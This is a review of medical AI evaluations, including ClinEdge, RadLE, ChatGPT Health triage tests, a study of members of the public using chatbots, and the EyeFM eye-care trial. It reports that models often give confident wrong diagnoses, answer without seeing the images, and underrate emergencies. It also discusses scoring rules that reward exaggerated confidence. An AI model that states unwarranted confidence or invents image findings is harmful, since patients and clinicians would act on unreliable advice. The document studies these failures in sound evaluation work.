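The other 11 cases were multiple-choice. To pass, a system had to choose the right option and read the image correctly. In Case 1, the researchers wrote a history that conflicted with the image. All seven systems chose the right option, but three failed because they misread the image. The pass rate on this case was 57% in *ClinEdge*, compared with the 100% that ordinary marking would have given.

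This rule catches errors that most benchmarks don't check for, but a system that guessed and then wrote a convincing account of the X-ray would still pass.

| System | Multiple choice (of 11) | Free response (of 21) | Total (of 32) | Mean quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | 2 | 6 | 8 | 2.58 |
| Sarvam 105B | 2 | 6 | 8 | 2.60 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2.42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2.33 |
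| Perplexity Sonar 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 2.55 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2.37 |
| DeepSeek Vision | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2.24 |

The systems passed 47 of the 224 evaluations, or 21.0% (95% confidence interval 16.2% to 26.8%). That interval treats all the answers as independent, but they cover only 26 clinical scenarios, six of which appear twice, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The table doesn't support a ranking, because the best and worst systems differed by three cases (McNemar's test, p = 0.55). Four of Perplexity's failures were technical, including an X-ray that didn't upload. Excluding those four cases, it passed 7 of 28, the same 25% as the two leaders.

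Most systems did no better than guessing on the 11 multiple-choice cases. With three to five options per case, random guessing would get roughly two to four right. The researchers had used some of the systems' own wrong free-response answers as incorrect options, which helps to explain both the low scores and why most systems chose the same wrong option in nine of the cases.

*ClinEdge* concludes from such shared errors that asking a second company's chatbot is not really a second opinion. All seven systems failed the same 11 of the 32 cases, compared with about six expected if each had failed 79% of the time independently. Pairs of systems received the same verdict on an average of 74.4% of cases, compared with 66.8% for independent failures. Shared errors therefore make a second chatbot a weaker check, but the verdicts still differed on about a quarter of the cases.

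### The same patients in two formats

Six scenarios appear in both formats, with the same patient and images. The table shows how many of the seven systems passed each version and how many verdicts changed between the two.

| Scenario | Passed multiple choice | Passed free response | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degenerative disease of the neck | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Pelvic injury | 1 | 1 | 2 |
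| Failed knee fixation | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Hip fracture with another illness | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Several leg injuries | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Childhood deformity on both sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total (of 42)** | **8** | **12** | **16** |

The paper argues that the format effect is real because the confidence interval for the share of changed verdicts, 25% to 53%, excludes zero. But some verdicts could change even if the format stayed the same, because chatbots can answer the same question differently on different days. The *ClinEdge* team saw this with ChatGPT, for example, which gave one diagnosis for the woman with the knee replacement on the day of grading and another on an earlier date. To isolate the effect of format, researchers would need to compare the share of changed verdicts with the share that change when they ask the same question twice, rather than with zero.

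*ClinEdge* has no systematic repeats, but its pass rate gives an upper estimate of how often verdicts would change by chance. If a system passes with probability *p* each time and the two attempts are independent, the verdict changes with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The systems passed 20 of the 84 paired evaluations, or 24%, so chance alone would change about 36% of the verdicts. The observed figure was 38%. Real repeats would probably change fewer than 36%, because some cases are consistently easy or hard for a given system.

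Luck is unlikely to explain the results for the neck scenario, since all seven systems passed one version and only one passed the other. Sharma's notes suggest this is because a system can pass a free-response question by mentioning every reasonable treatment, but has to choose one in a multiple-choice question. In the other five scenarios, 10 of 35 verdicts (29%) changed, and luck alone could produce 28%. *ClinEdge* therefore gives good evidence of a format effect for one patient and little for the rest, although changing the answer options in exam questions has changed scores in larger tests.

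### Doctors and access to the images

No doctors took the test. The paper describes the material as something that "a postgraduate surgical trainee is expected to handle", but without trainees' answers, nobody knows what share of the cases they would pass. The team plans to add physicians and repeated runs in the next version.

Having doctors answer the cases would also test the answer key. In the published pelvic case, the options are to operate from the front, from the back or from both sides. The key lists the front alone as correct, and five systems chose both. *ClinEdge* counts this as part of a general tendency to overtreat. But if several experienced surgeons also chose both, the case would show a difference of opinion rather than an error. The selection of cases may also exaggerate the tendency, because the team deliberately included patients for whom the right decision was to hold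 back.

It is also unclear whether all seven systems could read the scans. Sarvam, an Indian AI company, describes Sarvam 105B as a chat language model for reasoning, coding and similar work. Sarvam has a separate 3-billion-parameter model for images, which can write captions and read charts, tables and text. When it released the 105B model, Sarvam mentioned multimodal conversational models as a future step.

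*ClinEdge* used public interfaces, which may do more than the underlying model. Sarvam's Indus app lets users upload images for analysis, according to Particle.news' *Sarvam Launches Indus, a Multilingual AI App Powered by Its 105B Model*. The app might send an X-ray to another model and pass that model's description to the 105B model, or it might extract only the text in the image.

Sarvam 105B tied for first place with eight passes. If it had little or no information from the scans, it earned those passes mainly from the written cases, and the other systems' similar scores would be weak evidence of how well they read images. *ClinEdge* states that the written case alone doesn't determine the answer, but it reports no run without the images. Repeating all the cases without images would show whether the systems need them, and would take little effort.

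The 21% pass rate is therefore not an estimate of how often chatbots are right about ordinary patients, and the paper warns against reading it that way. A clinic sees many simple fractures for every hidden one. The results are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes a system can make, such as stopping after the first abnormality or reporting an implant that isn't there.

### RadLE's first version

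Unlike *ClinEdge*, RadLE compares models with radiologists and compares results across repeated runs. The first version had 50 difficult cases: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Two radiologists selected cases with a single clear diagnosis that a reader could make from the image alone. Every case came with the same prompt, which asked for the most specific diagnosis and gave no history or answer options.

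That design removes almost all of the textual shortcuts found in other benchmarks. A model that ignored the image could not tell one case from another, so a high score would be strong evidence that it could read images.

The graders, who did not know whose answers they were marking, gave one point for an exact diagnosis and half a point for a partly correct one. Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees 45%. GPT-5 scored 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29%, o3 23%, Grok-4 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 1%.

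Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported results for a newer model on the same private cases. The model scored 51% through the web interface and an average of 57% over three runs through the API. The team called it the first general-purpose model to outperform trainees.

The trainees' 45% is doubtful, however. The original paper also reports that they scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, and an overall average can't be lower than all three. Weighting those scores by the number of cases gives 56%, which would put Gemini behind the trainees on the web and about level with them through the API. The same calculation gives the radiologists 87% instead of 83%, while GPT-5's 30% is consistent with its separate scores. Gemini's improvement over GPT-5 is large either way, and since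 the models had no text to rely on, the most likely explanation is that Gemini reads these images better.

The three API runs scored 29.5, 26 and 30 out of 50. Each case is worth at most one point, so the marks on at least four cases must have changed between the second and third runs. The number may be much higher, because gains on some cases can cancel losses on others. These runs can't replace *ClinEdge*'s missing repeat rate, but they show that a model's total can change by eight percentage points when the test stays the same.

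### Marks for confidence in RadLE 2.0

The first version told models not to express uncertainty, so a model had to guess when it couldn't work out the answer. In the second version, a model rates its confidence in each answer from 0 to 4 and may also reply "I don't know", according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Ashoka University's profile of the radiologist who leads the project, *Suvrankar Datta*, dates the second version's technical report and leaderboard to July 2026. The second version has 200 cases and covers 16 models.

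The maximum score is 2,000 points, or 10 per case. Suppose three models receive an X-ray of a collapsed lung. The first answers "collapsed lung" with full confidence and gains 10 points. The second answers "pneumonia" with full confidence and loses 10. The third answers "I don't know" and scores zero. Ordinary accuracy gives the second and third models the same score, although only the second might lead a doctor to give the wrong treatment.

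The next table applies this rule to three imaginary readers who answer either with full confidence or not at all.

| Reader | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 70 | 0 | 65% | 600 |
| B | 130 | 30 | 40 | 65% | 1,000 |
| C | 110 | 10 | 80 | 55% | 1,000 |

Readers A and B solve the same number of cases, but B often recognises when it can't solve a case. Reader C solves fewer cases but makes up for it by making fewer errors.

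The radiologists scored 988.7 points and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. That 231-point gap is equivalent to replacing about 23 fully confident wrong answers with "I don't know". The gap was much smaller on raw accuracy, where the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, nearly matched the radiologists. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising when to hand a case to a human.

The size of the gap depends partly on the penalty the researchers chose. When a right answer gains as many points as a wrong one loses, a confident answer scores higher on average than "I don't know" whenever the reader is more than 50% sure. Many doctors would want to be much surer than that before acting on a cancer diagnosis. If a wrong answer lost 30 points instead of 10, the threshold would be 75%, and the models might rank differently.

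If intermediate confidence levels shrink the gain and the loss in proportion, readers who are more than 50% sure would expect to score higher by exaggerating their confidence. A reader who is 60% sure, for example, would expect to gain two points per case by claiming full confidence but only one by claiming half. To encourage honest ratings, the penalty for an error has to grow faster with confidence than the reward for a correct answer.

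Gemini 3 Pro trailed radiologists by 26 to 32 percentage points on the first version of RadLE, according to the published figures, but was almost level with them on the second. Because both results are for the same model, the narrower gap doesn't measure progress in AI. Much of the change must come from the new cases, the different panel of radiologists or the option to decline to answer.

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University, which runs RadLE, plans to add models on a rolling basis and to publish an analysis of their errors. The July 2026 ranking predates GPT-6 Astra.

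### Confident errors and ordinary patients

Both projects found that models often give wrong answers with confidence. *ClinEdge* reports that no system expressed doubt, asked for better images or declined to answer in any case it failed. DeepSeek was a partial exception, because it responded that a CT scan in the pelvic case had not been uploaded. But the prompts didn't invite doubt, and chatbots usually try to answer what a user asks.

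RadLE 2.0 is stronger evidence because it explicitly allowed models to decline cases. According to The Decoder, several leading commercial models still gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence. Open-weight and medical models attempted nearly every case. The research team thinks several models would have scored much better if they had declined more often. Muse Spark did well at handing over cases, and such differences between models suggest that developers can influence this behaviour.

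RadLE applies best to difficult diagnoses from preselected images. In the first version, the radiologists who submitted the cases supplied an image that contained the answer. In a hospital, a radiologist may have to find the abnormality among hundreds of images from one CT scan, compare it with earlier scans and consider the patient's history. Cases chosen for a clear diagnosis are also a poor test of how often a model reports disease in healthy patients. These false positives were the main weakness of the systems that Lotfinia and colleagues compared with radiologists.

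*ClinEdge* is closer to a real consultation in one respect, because many of its questions are about what to do next. But its patients came from one clinical network and mostly needed orthopaedic care, so its pass rates are little guide to how well models handle heart scans or skin cancer. A sample of consecutive patients from several hospitals, including those with normal scans, would show how often these errors occur in practice. Doctors would need to answer the same cases as the models, with the same information and the same option to say they don't know.

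## Repeat tests on newer models and studies of AI advice in use

When *Nature Medicine* published the stress tests by Gu and colleagues in June 2026, critics objected that the models were out of date. The newest model in the preprint was GPT-5, and OpenAI had since released GPT-5.5. Gu and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection in the preprint, where they reported that scores improved across model generations even under the stricter conditions, but that the gains were modest and the models remained brittle.

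Yishan Wong reran the study's released code and reported a score of 79 out of 100 for GPT-5.5 Pro, against 69 for the best earlier model. The higher score suggests progress, but if each point stands for one question, the difference has a standard error of about six points and could be due to chance. The total also doesn't show why the newer model did better. The release couldn't include the journal questions, so the rerun can't update the NEJM and JAMA results.

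### Newer models without the images

*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) compared 28 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 1,116 questions about science in general, with and without the images. Average accuracy was 35.5% with the images and 21.0% without. The models explicitly noted that an image was missing in only 9.2% of the text-only runs. Answering without the image therefore didn't end with the 2025 models, but an average over 28 models can't show whether the strongest ones still do it.

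*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and four other models on 4,751 questions from ten domains, again with and without the images. The images added only 1.2 percentage points on MedXpertQA-MM, compared with 77.3 points on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents. The medical result is more extreme than the one above, but it is probably misleading, because Asadi and colleagues' figures imply gains of 17 to 40 points on MedXpertQA-MM for three leading models.

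The set-up may explain the gap. Four of the five models could write only 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, which cut long answers short. A model that can't finish reasoning about a hard case may do badly with or without the scan. GPT-5.5 also contributed little to the result, since only 805 of its 4,751 pairs of answers were complete. The paper calls these observations exploratory.

*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tested models on 171 image questions from the Spanish examination for specialist training. Gemma-3-27B got 116 right with the correct image, 119 with no image and 115 with an image from another question. MedGemma-27B got 107, 111 and 108. The images changed 13% to 20% of the models' answers, but they turned right answers wrong about as often as they turned wrong answers right.

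Each model got 56% to 58% of the questions right in all three conditions, so more than half were answerable from the text. That can't fully explain the result, because about a third of the answers were wrong and the correct image could have improved them. Both models came out before the 2025 examination, so this is a new test of fairly old models. Neither medical comparison includes GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2.

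### Consistent answers and missed findings

A newer model may give more consistent answers without reading images well. The PSF-Med Leaderboard tracks how often models change their answers when a question about a chest X-ray is reworded. Claude Opus 5 changed its answer for 5.8% of question pairs in the PadChest X-ray collection and 10.6% in the VinDr collection.

Its accuracy figures are less reassuring. On 500 PadChest questions, it scored 72.0% and answered Yes 14.8% of the time, although Yes was correct for 40.4%. The model was therefore right on 292 of the 298 questions whose answer was No, but on only 68 of the 202 whose answer was Yes. On VinDr, where the answer was always Yes, it was right on 75 of 500. Such questions mostly ask whether a finding is present, so the model was probably missing disease far more often than reporting it falsely. The open-weight systems that Lotfinia and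 colleagues tested had the opposite fault. Answering No so often may also partly explain why Claude's answers were so steady. The run appears to have had extended reasoning turned off, and the model might do better with it on.

Repeating a question in the same words can also expose errors that a single run misses. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, which come in families of four close variants and are not meant to require expertise. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

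The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on every repeated try and across the variants, they succeeded on 85.8% of the families on average. Some of this drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent attempts, will get four in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61%. The drop still matters in a hospital, where a patient's scan may go to the model only once.

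Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. That share depends partly on how many of the questions had images. Kelly and colleagues also kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had failed, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be on easy, everyday questions.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

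Even a model that reads every case correctly depends on users to give it the facts and understand its answers. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this interaction with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read a scenario describing symptoms at home, chose a level of care from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind that choice. Three groups consulted one model each (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches and trusted health sites.

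The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows percentages of responses or conversations.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition to the participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |

Participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care, which chatbot users did less than 44.2% of the time.

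Much of the loss happened before the model gave any advice. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those 16 participants supplied more later. The rest of the loss came after the model gave advice. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions in the participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so people were barely able to pick out the good suggestions. The models sometimes made mistakes too. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

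Bean and colleagues then checked whether a benchmark could have predicted these results. They picked 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions and compared each model's score on them with its users' results, scenario by scenario. The two were largely uncorrelated, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users' success rate was below 20%. Noise may partly explain the weak correlation, since one scenario had only six matching questions and another had ten. But this noise can't explain the overall gap between the models alone and the people using them.

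Simulated patients were also a poor substitute. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results by scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

The participants weren't ill, and the models date from 2024. A newer chatbot that asks better questions might recover some of the missing information. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at asking for context and at recognising when someone may need urgent care. Only another study with real users could show whether that closes the gap.

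### Emergencies in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had sent it 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex or a friend's false reassurance (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

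Those 64 responses came from two scenarios. One was an asthma attack, which ChatGPT Health rated too low in 28 of 32 responses. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, which it rated too low in five of 32. It made no such errors in 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. The 52% therefore mostly reflects one asthma case, and different emergencies could have produced a much lower or higher figure.

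Another result shows brittleness more clearly. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health a case in which a patient reported weeks of suicidal thoughts and had thought about taking pills. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 versions of the case, but in none once the researchers added normal laboratory results, which don't make such a patient any safer.

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) soon challenged the triage figure in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, arguing that the test resembled an exam because it required models to answer with a letter from A to D and discouraged them from asking questions. They tested five other models on an asthma case that they supplied themselves, 25 times in each format.

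| Model | Correct with a forced letter (of 25) | Correct in its own words (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | 25 |

The answer format determined the result for three of the models. But when Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the original study's prompts, which also require a letter answer, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only seven of 16 asthma versions and nine of 16 ketoacidosis versions. The wording of a case evidently matters as well as the answer format, and its effect varies by model.

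The critics couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because it was not available in their region. Its written explanations suggest that the letter format was not the only problem. In the asthma case, the tool wrote that carbon dioxide was rising, an early sign of failing breathing, but that this didn't prove an immediate danger. A patient who read that explanation without the letter might still have stayed at home.

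Later models did better on a different set of written questions about breathing problems. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in four of 50 responses to high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in 11. The cases differ from the January ones, so the lower rates don't measure how much ChatGPT has improved. Underestimating the urgency of 8% of high-risk cases would still be serious for a service with millions of users.

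### A trial with images of the eye

The studies with the public and with ChatGPT Health used only text, so they can't show what happens when a model reads a real patient's scan. *An eyecare foundation model for clinical assistance*, published by Wu, Qian and colleagues in August 2025, reports a randomised trial that did use images. The trial tested EyeFM, a multimodal model trained on 14.5 million eye images paired with clinical text. At a screening centre in China, 668 people at high risk of retinal disease each saw one of 16 ophthalmologists, half of whom worked with EyeFM.

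The doctors with EyeFM correctly diagnosed 92.2% of patients, compared with 75.4% for those without it. Their referral decisions were correct for 92.2% of patients, compared with 80.5%. Their patients were also more likely to follow advice to see a specialist (33.7% compared with 20.2%).

A trial with new patients is much better evidence of clinical value than a score on a public quiz. However, each group had only eight doctors, so differences in their skill may account for some of the gap. Ashraf, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *The rise of multimodal foundation models in medicine and ophthalmology*, add that the trial took place at a single centre, dealt mainly with common retinal diseases and did not track patients' long-term eyesight. They also report that the doctors were better at confirming normal eyes and EyeFM was better at detecting abnormal ones, which may be why the combination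 worked.

EyeFM is a specialised system that supported eye doctors, so its success is weak evidence about a general-purpose chatbot reading a chest X-ray. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* notes that most comparisons of language models with clinicians use simulated cases and don't establish safety or effectiveness in care. A trial of one model also can't show whether benchmark scores predict results for patients. To test this, researchers would have to give doctors in the same clinics several models with different scores and see whether the higher-scoring ones led to better diagnoses.
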